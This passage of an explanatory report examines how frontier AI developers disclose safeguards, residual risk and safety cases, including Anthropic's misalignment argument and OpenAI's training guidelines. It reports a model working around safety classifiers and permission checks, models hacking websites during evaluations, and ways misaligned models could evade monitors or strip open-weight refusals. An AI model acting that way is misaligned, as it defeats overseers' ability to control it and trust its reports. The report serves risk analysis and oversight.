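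The Frontier Model Forum notes that results may depend on the testers' financial incentives, their tools and limits on how fast they can send requests. Many developers therefore give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have. A low success rate is much less reassuring if the testers had only a few days and a small reward.

### Models with openly released weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download, change and run the model. After publication, the developer can no longer vet users, monitor them or close their accounts, and protecting those weights from theft becomes pointless. The developer also can't withdraw the model, because it can't delete other people's copies.

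When a developer releases a model's weights, the model's trained refusals are included, but users can remove them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo this training. Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a method called *unlearning*, but a user may be able to restore it with a little further training. They can also leave dangerous material out of the original training data so that the model doesn't learn it directly. However, a user who has the material can supply it through further training or in a prompt, so this probably does more to stop novices than experts.

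Developers can also publish filters, such as Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard, which are classifiers that other companies can run alongside a model. They help a business protect its customers, but an attacker who has downloaded a model can run it without them. Defences outside the model are more robust. For instance, a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen for suspicious orders whichever model the customer used.

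For an open model, the developer should separate the mitigations that come with the weights from those that exist only on its own service, because a block rate from the developer's website does not apply to a downloaded copy. The developer should also report what happened when skilled testers tried to remove the safeguards, including how many examples and how much computing power they needed, and what the model could do afterwards. If it relies on other companies to add filters, it should say so.

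A developer should explain a decision to release a model's weights more fully than a decision to offer a model it hosts itself. If it finds a serious flaw in a hosted model, it can repair its filters or shut off access. Once the weights are public, it can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one. The developer should therefore disclose which test results would have stopped the release.

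### Models used inside the company

Frontier developers increasingly use their own models to write code, produce training data and test other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model doing this work could manipulate safety research, insert weaknesses into code or corrupt its successors' training data. The paper covers models used internally even if they are also available to the public, because a model can pose different risks when it has access to the developer's own systems.

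Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions for developers and prioritise four, which they think offer large benefits at little cost or risk to companies. The four are what safety mitigations apply to these models; which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it would respond to them; how the models' abilities differ from those of public models; and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

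The share of changes that experts review measures coverage, and it has the same weakness as the share of traffic a filter screens. If experts review 60 percent of changes, outsiders need to know who or what selects those changes, because a model that could predict which changes would escape review could put its harmful ones among them.

Developers should also give context for rates of bad behaviour. In the September system card, Anthropic reported that its internal monitoring had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (model outputs), which could still mean almost 100 cases in a million. The figure leaves out any cases that the monitors missed or that occurred in unmonitored work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended monitoring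 to cover "most other forms" of internal work by its frontier agents. A fuller disclosure would identify the forms that are still unmonitored and explain why.

Charnock and colleagues also want to know how hard a company has tried to defeat its own monitors, for instance by prompting or training a model to fool them. Outsiders can help with this testing. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

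There are reasonable objections to disclosure. It could help rivals and attackers, and a misaligned model could use the details to avoid the monitors. News that a company has moved more computing power to internal research could push its competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues believe companies can handle most of these problems by publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted reviewers. They propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, because internal use can change without a product launch that would prompt a new system card.

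A company that has to publish failures in its internal safeguards may avoid looking for them. Confidential reviews reduce the embarrassment, but a regulator may still object to what it learns. Developers should disclose how they tested these safeguards, even if they keep some of the results private, so that a company that has barely tested them has to admit it.

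## How can a disclosure show that a mitigation reduces a particular risk?

To show that a filter reduces a particular risk, a developer has to connect the filter to a threat model, test it against that threat model, and compare the remaining risk with the risk it is willing to accept. Without these steps, even a full report of the filter's coverage, test results and failures can leave readers unsure which risk the filter reduces and by how much.

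### Four levels of linkage

A disclosure can link a risk to a mitigation at four levels, each stronger than the last. The sample sentences below are from an imaginary developer worried that criminals could use its model to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom.

| Level | What the developer publishes | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate lists | "The risks we track include cyberattacks and biological weapons. Our safeguards include classifiers, account checks and red-teaming." |
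| 2 | A mapping of mitigation to risk | "We built our cyber classifier to stop criminals from using the model to break into hospital networks." |
| 3 | A mapping with evidence of effect | "The classifier screens 90 percent of traffic. For four weeks, testers with the skills of a ransomware gang sent it requests from every stage of a hospital attack, and it blocked 95 percent of them." |
| 4 | Residual risk compared with a limit | "With the classifier running, we expect criminals to succeed in 0.4 to 4.4 attacks a year with our model's help. Our limit is 5." |

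If a disclosure lists risks and safeguards separately, a reader can't tell whether any safeguard addresses cyberattacks, since the classifiers might screen only for biology. A mapping from each risk to its safeguards shows this, and a security specialist can use it to judge whether a classifier is a sensible defence against ransomware gangs. But the mapping only describes what the developer hopes the classifier will do. The summary table in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a mapping of this kind and includes a verdict in words.

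*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies separately on whether they disclose their risks, their mitigations, how the two correspond, and how well the mitigations work. A company can therefore get credit for disclosing its risks and mitigations without explaining which mitigations address which risks. The index has an indicator for risk thresholds, but none for residual risk measured against them.

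Evidence that a mitigation reduces a risk has to come from tests based on the same threat model as the claim. Anthropic's 2025 public demo tested its classifiers on questions about chemical weapons, so the results are little evidence of how well the classifiers reduce the risk from ransomware. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes that specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm, and that testers then try to get the model to answer them. A representative set is difficult to write when there are many paths to harm, as with malware. For malware, the paper suggests choosing tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to legitimate programming, because if testers can't get the model's help with those, they probably can't get it with other malware either.

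Even good evidence that a mitigation reduces a risk doesn't show that it reduces the risk enough. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), developers have mostly followed rules that require certain mitigations after a certain test result. Because they don't measure the risk itself, they can't tell how much the mitigations reduce it or justify calling them sufficient. To show that the mitigations are sufficient, they need to estimate the residual risk and compare it with a limit.

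### The arithmetic for one pathway

A pathway is one route from an attempt to a harm, such as a gang using the model to write software that locks a hospital's files. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the risk of a pathway is the product of how often people attempt it, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm each success does. With one mitigation added, the formula becomes:

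expected harm = attempts × chance of success × (1 − coverage × effectiveness) × harm per success

The term in brackets is the share of attempts that gets past the mitigation.

In a hypothetical case, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with the model's help and 1 percent succeed, which gives 10 successful attacks, each costing $20 million. The developer then adds a filter that covers 90 percent of attempts and blocks 95 percent of those, so 14.5 percent of all attempts get through and successful attacks fall to 1.45 a year.

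| Situation (all figures invented) | Successful attacks per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | $200 million |
| Filter with 90% coverage and 95% effectiveness | 1.45 | $29 million |
| Same filter with 50% coverage | 5.25 | $105 million |
| 90% filter, plus account reviews that stop 80% of what remains | 0.29 | $5.8 million |
| 90% filter, plus account reviews that stop only what the filter already stopped | 1.45 | $29 million |
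| 90% filter alone, after a new model doubles the chance of success | 2.9 | $58 million |

Leaving out any of these figures restricts what a reader can conclude. Without the number of attempts or the chance of success, the reader can work out that the filter cuts successful attacks by 85.5 percent, but not how many remain. If the developer omits coverage, "95 percent effective" is consistent with anywhere from 0.5 to 10 successful attacks a year. If it omits effectiveness, "90 percent of traffic" is consistent with anywhere from 1 to 10. Without the harm per success, readers can't compare the risk of hospital attacks with other kinds of risk. And if the developer doesn't publish its limit, readers may know that 1.45 successful attacks a year remain, but not whether that is within the limit.

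Developers can measure coverage and effectiveness themselves, but they have to estimate how many people will attack. The Frontier Model Forum describes early work that combines safeguard tests with experts' estimates of the number of adversaries, their resources, and the time they would spend trying to get around the safeguards.

The formula counts every blocked attempt as a failure, although a blocked criminal may carry on without the model. Suppose 0.3 percent of attempts, or 3 attacks a year, would succeed without AI. The unfiltered model would add 7, and the filter would cut that addition to about 1. The absolute risk would then be about 4 attacks a year, and the marginal risk about 1.

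Safeguards can also slow attackers down without stopping them, and Clymer and colleagues use this delay to estimate risk. Testers record how long they need to get harmful requests answered. The developer adds that time to the time an amateur would need with an unprotected model, and experts estimate how long amateurs would keep trying. Suppose that ten weeks of work with an unprotected model gives an amateur a 5 percent chance of success, and that getting around the safeguards takes another six weeks. The amateur now needs sixteen weeks for the same chance, and anyone who gives up after ten has a smaller chance than before. The developer multiplies these chances by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success to estimate yearly harm, which it can compare with its limit. Under this method, a jailbreak that takes months to find raises the estimate much less than one that takes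 an afternoon, whereas a simple block rate might not distinguish them.

Some mitigations change other parts of the formula. If hospitals keep good backups, each successful attack does less harm, and if they repair known software flaws, fewer attempts succeed. A developer that helps hospitals do this can claim a reduction in risk even if its filter stops no more requests than before, but it should show which figure changed and by how much.

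### Why layers cannot simply be multiplied

Developers usually rely on several mitigations at once, an approach called *defence in depth*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it in their safety plans. The argument for it is that if the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is the product of the shares that each layer misses. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody states how much protection each one adds.

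In the hospital case, suppose the developer adds a team that reviews accounts and suspends suspected criminals, and that this team would stop 80 percent of attempts by itself. If its mistakes are independent of the filter's, it also stops 80 percent of the attempts that the filter misses, and 0.29 successful attacks remain. But if the team reviews only accounts that the filter has flagged, it stops only attempts that the filter would have stopped anyway, and 1.45 successful attacks remain. The team's own success rate is 80 percent in both cases, so a reader who sees only that rate can't tell how many attacks the team prevents.

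Most real layers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rule for two layers that face the same inputs. The share of attacks that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses by itself, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If ρ is zero, the formula reduces to p₁p₂. In the hospital case, p₁ is 0.145 and p₂ is 0.2. A correlation of 0.3 gives 0.71 successful attacks a year, more than twice the 0.29 expected with no correlation, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.99. The highest correlation possible for these two layers, about 0.82, gives 1.45.

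The rule doesn't fully describe a working system, because attackers adapt to each layer and one layer may alter what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked a complete set of seven safeguards on two small, older open models. Wherever the data allowed a clear comparison, multiplying the separate results understated both how many attacks got past the complete set and how many harmless requests it refused. Frontier systems may behave differently, but a developer can find out only by testing its own layers together.

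Layers are likely to share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's test of programs that different people wrote independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Later researchers found the same pattern in code written by twelve AI models. When they combined five programs by majority vote, reliability improved less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. A developer that uses one language model to check another may have this problem too, since both models could overlook the same disguised request.

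A developer that claims credit for several layers of mitigation should publish the result for all of them combined and explain why it expects them to fail in different ways. Two classifiers that each block 95 percent of attacks may miss many of the same ones if they were trained on the same examples. An identity check and a text classifier are less likely to fail together because they work differently.

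### Why a mapping goes out of date

If a new model doubles the chance of success to 2 percent, 2.9 successful attacks remain, even though the filter's coverage and effectiveness are unchanged. A developer with a limit of 2 successful attacks would have met it with the old model but would exceed it with the new one. A promise of "the same safeguards as before" in a system card therefore doesn't show that the risk is unchanged.

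A more capable model may also attract more criminals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* leaves out this connection between the chance of success and the number of attackers to keep the calculations manageable. The omission could matter a good deal in the hospital case, where 50 percent more attempts would raise the number of successful attacks from 2.9 to 4.35.

Safeguards can weaken even if the model doesn't change. Far more people look for jailbreaks after release than during testing, and whoever finds one can share it. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their illustrative figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because amateurs needed time to make use of the jailbreak. A developer that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would have acted in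 time. A one-month response would be too slow for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes most current risk models as snapshots of a likely attack against an assumed defence, although attackers and defenders keep changing their tactics. Analysts can build these changes into the model, which requires many more uncertain figures, or keep the model simple and update it often. Frequent updates seem more practical for public disclosures. The developer should attach a date and a model version to each link between a risk and a mitigation, and list the events that would prompt a new estimate, such as a more capable model, a serious jailbreak or a large increase in users.

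### Do such numbers give false precision?

Much of a figure such as 1.45 may be guesswork. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Adding detail to a model may make this worse. The experts at the workshop doubted that complex models are worthwhile where data are sparse, because the results may depend heavily on poorly founded assumptions. Many models also assume that their figures are independent of one another, although ten figures form 45 pairs that might be correlated. Jackson and colleagues consider the assumption of independence "rarely justified".

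The problem is worst for rare catastrophes. Hospitals would soon learn whether a forecast of 10 attacks a year was roughly right. But if a developer puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 1 in 1,000 when the true chance is 1 in 100, there is still a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without one, so experience would probably not reveal the tenfold error. Averages can also mislead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that its ranges cover uncertainty about the average and probably understate the total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm.

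Attackers who adapt to a mitigation cause a different difficulty. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a similar formula that US officials used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. The formula leaves out correlations among its terms that can reverse its ranking of risks. For example, attackers may avoid a well-defended target and choose another. In the hospital case, if criminals send every request through the unfiltered 10 percent of traffic, successful attacks return to 10 a year. Cox prefers models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each option before choosing a defence.

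These are good reasons not to treat 1.45 as a fact, but weaker reasons to publish no estimate. A developer that releases a model has already judged the remaining risk acceptable, and outsiders can't examine that judgement unless the developer discloses it. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but believe that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

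Developers can show uncertainty by publishing ranges. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts give a best guess for each figure and the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and a computer simulation combines them. In the hospital case, if criminals make anywhere from 300 to 3,000 attempts a year, between 0.4 and 4.4 attacks succeed. The whole range is below a limit of 5, so uncertainty about the number of attempts doesn't affect the conclusion. If the filter might also be only 80 percent effective, the upper end rises to 8.4, and the developer can no longer claim to be within its limit. The upper end matters most in such a comparison, but it may still be too low because any list of scenarios leaves some out.

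A developer can also rank its options without trusting the absolute numbers. Extending the filter to all traffic would cut successful attacks from 1.45 to 0.5, while raising its effectiveness to 99 percent would cut them only to 1.09. With ten times as many attempts, both results would be ten times larger, but full coverage would still be the better choice. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about whole models, which may give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which measure would help most.

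The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts rankings in words, such as "moderate" and "critical", as well as numerical ranges, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. But unless the developer defines its labels, a claim that a risk is "moderate" is as hard to dispute as a claim that it has been "sufficiently minimised".

Perhaps the most useful thing a developer can publish is what evidence would change its conclusion. In the hospital case, with a limit of 2 successful attacks a year and 90 percent coverage, the developer stays within its limit only if the filter stops at least 89 percent of the attempts it screens. It can publish this figure in advance. If outside testers later find that the filter stops only 85 percent, everyone can see that the estimated number of successful attacks exceeds the limit, and the developer has to respond or explain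 why the test was wrong.

Specific numbers also help experts catch mistakes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports a test in which a cybersecurity expert received twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, and disputed those three. The test involved only one expert, in a field with more data than most, but he could not have done the same with twelve statements that AI "significantly" increases a risk.

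How precisely a developer should estimate residual risk depends on the harm. Ransomware attacks are frequent enough to count, so outsiders can reasonably ask for an estimate and compare it with later events. For an engineered pandemic, a tested mapping between the mitigation and the risk, with a clear account of what would change the developer's mind, is more useful than a precise numerical estimate.

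### Risks without mitigations, and mitigations without risks

When a developer lists its risks beside its mitigations, some risks may have no matching mitigation, and vice versa. A risk with no mitigation isn't necessarily a failure, because the developer may have accepted the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that in standard risk management, an organisation compares each risk with its criteria and either accepts the risk or mitigates it and then assesses it again.

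When a disclosure lists no mitigation for a risk, the developer may consider the model too weak to cause the harm, as Anthropic did for novel biological and chemical weapons in February 2026. Or the developer may be relying on someone else, such as the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. It may know of no measure that works, or it may have overlooked the risk. Outsiders would react very differently to each of these explanations, so the developer should state its reason where the mitigation would have been listed. If it knows of no measure that works, it should also explain why it released the model anyway.

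Monitoring mainly detects problems, so it reduces harm only if someone acts on the alerts in time. If a monitor flags a ransomware gang on Friday and nobody reads the alert until Monday, the monitor does nothing to prevent an attack that weekend. A developer that lists monitoring as a mitigation should therefore report what happens after an alert and how quickly.

Outsiders can't test whether a mitigation works unless they know which harm it should reduce. Suppose a developer reports that it limits how many requests each account can send per hour but doesn't explain why. The limit might slow down attackers who need many attempts to find a jailbreak, or it might only save computing power. Staff who don't know the limit's purpose may relax it when customers complain. An unexplained safeguard can also be a sign of an undisclosed risk. If a company trains its model not to write targeted political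 messages but doesn't list manipulation among its risks, readers have reason to ask what it found in testing.

Some measures, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, can't be matched to a single risk because many other mitigations depend on them. The developer can state this as a condition of its results, for example by saying that its figures for its filters hold only while the weights remain secure. It shouldn't count the same security measures as an extra layer of protection against every risk on its list.

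A grid with one row for each threat model and one column for each mitigation would make this easier to check. Each cell would contain the expected effect and the evidence for it, so empty rows and columns would be easy to spot. Readers could also see where a developer depends too heavily on one measure. If the same classifier is the main defence in every row, a single jailbreak could raise several risks at once.

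## How do developers argue that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Developers justify the risk that remains after mitigation in three main ways. They publish a rule in advance that allows a model to go ahead once certain mitigations are in place, produce regular risk reports, or make a safety case for a particular decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each use more than one of these.

### If-then rules

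An if-then rule links a capability threshold to the mitigations a developer must have once a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) requires OpenAI to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before releasing a model that reaches the "High" threshold. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

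Outsiders can easily check part of such a rule. If OpenAI announced that a model had reached "High" and released it with no safeguards, anyone could see that the company had broken the rule. Checking whether a model has reached the threshold is much harder, because the developer makes that judgement.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard this can be. A model can reach it if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In an example from Anthropic's policy, ordinary progress is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power each year, so doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). To apply the threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without much help from AI and then judge whether AI plausibly caused the speedup, neither of which outsiders can observe.

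If-then rules can still push a company to do difficult work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's revision, describes what it took to make models resistant to jailbreaks. Engineers had to build classifiers into the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that offered the models had to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities. The employee believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant without something very much like the if-then rule.

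### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped this commitment. The official reason was the competitive problem described earlier, that a cautious company might stop while less cautious ones carried on. The essay adds reasons that relate more to how if-then rules work.

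Tests often fail to show which side of a threshold a model is on. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its weapons safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in this position can add safeguards early that it may not need, or wait for proof and possibly act too late.

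The requirements at the next thresholds would also have been extremely difficult to meet. Staff generally understood them to include protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach these thresholds within two years. The employee saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or taking a step with a similar effect.

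The employee felt that this put "distortive pressures" on Anthropic's risk assessments. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold could halt the company's main work, staff have a strong reason to conclude from ambiguous results that the model has not yet crossed it.

The employee wanted the change, and their views don't settle whether it was a good one. A commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep, because a company needs no commitment to do what it would have done anyway. The employee acknowledges that many people thought Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, although the policy had always allowed revisions.

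### What a risk report contains, and what critics think was lost

Version 3 keeps capability thresholds, but its industry-wide recommendations mostly call for a "strong argument" for safety rather than particular measures. For misaligned models, a developer should argue strongly that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. At first, this argument can rely mainly on the models' limited capabilities. As models improve, it will probably also need restrictions on them, monitoring, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive people.

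Anthropic makes its own arguments in its risk reports, which must explain how capabilities, threat models and mitigations fit together, assess the overall risk, and give its reasoning on whether the benefits justify that risk. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic assessed both the marginal risk of its models and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment prevents a company from calling its risk acceptable merely because its rivals are just as dangerous.

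Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It rated the risks as low, and argued that continuing kept it in a position to do useful things, such as developing safety practices that others could adopt and informing the world about AI. But Anthropic could make the same argument if the risks were higher, as long as it still believed the world was better off with it at the frontier. So outsiders can't tell from this test how much risk would be too much.

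The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy at any time and that its design relies on flexibility and strong arguments, so "the central principle is trust". Readers have to judge whether an argument is strong under the new policy, whereas under an if-then rule they can compare a list of required mitigations with what the company did. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

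The August 2026 report also announced new definitions of the thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi worries that the weapons threshold now covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, leaving out other ways it might help. He wants companies to honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because a company in a hurry to release a model can usually find a reason why the threshold shouldn't count. He was sceptical of risk reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic used them to disclose alarming facts that it could have kept to itself.

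### Anthropic's argument about misaligned models

Anthropic piloted this kind of report in October 2025. In the pilot, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was very low but not fully negligible. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic explained that the team defended a few dozen small claims and then wrote a couple of pages on each of nine ways harm could occur. The August 2026 report organises a similar argument under eight main claims, which makes it easier to see how the claims depend on one another.

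The threat is that a model with extensive access to an organisation's systems uses that access, on its own initiative, in ways that make severe harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including undermining safety research, planting weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models, copying itself to outside computers, and interfering with decisions in major governments. Most of the analysis concerns Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

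Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. *Known* misalignment is what it already has reason to believe exists. *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across many situations, and *unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in particular ones. For each kind:

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that mitigations fail to prevent

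Anthropic then adds the three results together. It argues separately that there is little risk from other pathways or from people who make a model misaligned on purpose.

| Claim | Rests mainly on | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities | The models | Claims 2 to 6 lose much of their support |
| 2. Known misalignment causes little expected harm | The models | Only Claim 5 limits the harm from a problem that already exists |
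| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The models and their training | Only Claim 6 is left, and Anthropic makes it with less confidence |
| 4. Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment causes little expected harm | The models | Only Claim 5 limits the harm |
| 5. Mitigations would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Mitigations | The argument depends on Claims 2 and 4 |
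| 6. Mitigations are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Mitigations | The argument depends on Claim 3 |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Anthropic's list of pathways | The total risk could be high even if every other claim is true |
| 8. There is little risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | The difficulty of doing this unnoticed, and a lack of motive | Anthropic has underestimated a separate source of risk |

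Claim 1 matters most. *Covert capabilities* are a model's abilities to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to examine and control it. Anthropic has seen no signs of severe hidden misalignment and treats this as evidence that there is none. That inference is reasonable only if its methods would probably have revealed such misalignment.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance, before any testing, that a model is severely misaligned, and that the tests never raise false alarms. If the tests catch 90 percent of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If the tests catch only 10 percent because models have covert capabilities, a clean result lowers it only to about 9 percent. These invented numbers show why Claims 3 and 4 depend on Claim 1.

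For Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to make many harmful attempts, that some of these would happen where monitoring is in place, that the monitoring would probably detect at least one, and that staff would then prevent the harm. Detection would be less likely if the model could deliberately undermine oversight, so this argument also depends on the model lacking that ability. The evidence about the models and the evidence about the mitigations are therefore not independent, and a single mistake about covert capabilities could weaken both. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

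Even modest doubt about Claim 1 can therefore account for most of the estimated risk. For example, if Anthropic were 95 percent sure of the claim, and its being false would make the risk 100 times higher, the overall risk would be about six times what it would be if the claim were certain (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95).

Anthropic's argument that the risk from unknown pervasive misalignment is acceptable depends almost entirely on Claim 3. Anthropic makes no claim about how much harm such misalignment would do, and is only moderately confident that its mitigations would prevent a catastrophe. thezvi rejects even moderate confidence, because if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would already have failed to notice it.

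Anthropic supports Claim 3 with its experience of earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the new ones, its alignment tests, and experiments in which it deliberately made models misaligned. The models in those experiments did not misbehave subtly, so Anthropic expects it would notice similar misalignment that arose by accident. It became less confident of this after failures at OpenAI led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. thezvi adds that Anthropic had overlooked three cases of its own, in which a model hacked real websites during an evaluation, until the events at OpenAI prompted a review.

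Claim 7 can fail even if the other seven are true. Anthropic defends it largely by saying that it thought carefully about possible pathways and has an argument for each. thezvi replies that if a company can deal with eight dangers it has thought of, that is weak evidence that it could deal with one it hasn't. The February threat model also included innocent mistakes that a model might make in high-stakes situations, but the August version excludes honest mistakes. In thezvi's view, most of the harm at OpenAI was incidental to what the models were trying to do, so a threat model focused on intentional harm could miss similar events.

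Anthropic lists four main limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as the models grow, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. All four concern the models, and an appendix covers the limitations of monitoring. Anthropic also disclosed that it had not yet reviewed the records of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

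Taken at face value, the claims would support a rating of "very low" rather than the "low" that Anthropic chose. In an April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had called the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models. The rating has therefore risen, but readers can't tell by how much, because Anthropic gives no numbers and has changed the threat model. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument from outside in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the report and Anthropic could have vetoed their review.

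### Safety cases at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A safety case covers a system only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), so a case for training a model inside a closed environment does not justify giving the same model to staff, let alone the public. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) proposed that both companies and regulators could use safety cases for AI.

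OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026, during a pause in the training of its most capable models. It now believes that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Bu Shuqing reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should find and repair training tasks that accidentally reward cheating, secure the closed environments in which models run, and keep records that nobody can alter. Training should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert by a set deadline.

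Once the training team has written its safety case, another team member looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes up both in a dissent report. The training team must respond. A group of senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then reviews the case, and any of them can veto the run. This is stricter than the procedure in the Preparedness Framework, where management can reject the safety group's advice. OpenAI also wants a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem, such as a new security flaw, that invalidates the case.

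In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company was putting this into practice. OpenAI keeps models in closed environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse for public release. A model needs a review before moving to the next stage. Frontier training no longer has live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes someone to notice a problem and give the order, which could be much longer.

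OpenAI admits that its safety cases fall short of aviation or nuclear practice, and this is especially true of safety cases for training. An aircraft manufacturer can test a finished design and expect later copies to behave the same way, while a model keeps changing as it trains. The developer can't describe the finished model in advance, so a safety case for training has to rely heavily on containment and a fast response.

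Outsiders can check little of this unless they see the safety cases and the dissent reports. OpenAI's guidelines give auditors enough access to verify the arguments and require the company to publish its findings after investigating a serious misalignment incident. If those findings showed that training had continued after an alert went unanswered, readers would know that OpenAI had not followed its guidelines.

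Google DeepMind combines if-then rules with safety cases. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one. The safety case has to show that the mitigations are sufficient. This approach depends more on noticing when a model reaches a threshold than Anthropic's does, because Anthropic publishes risk reports on a schedule and has to assess its models even when none has crossed a new threshold.

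The framework also calls for stronger security for the weights of more powerful models, according to *DeepMind AI safety report explores the perils of “misaligned” AI*. The framework treats manipulation as a "low-velocity" threat that society's existing defences can help contain. This could be a good reason to accept the risk, but outsiders can judge it only if Google DeepMind identifies the defences and shows how well they work against its models.

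### Arguing towards a decision already made

A structured argument is much easier to criticise than a general assurance. If Anthropic had written only that it considered the risk low, thezvi could not have singled out Claim 6 as implausible or explained why Claim 7 needed better evidence. But a developer also chooses which threats to discuss, so a reader can check every claim in a report and still learn nothing about a danger the developer left out. The August report, for example, has no main threat model for cyberattacks, which thezvi finds odd.

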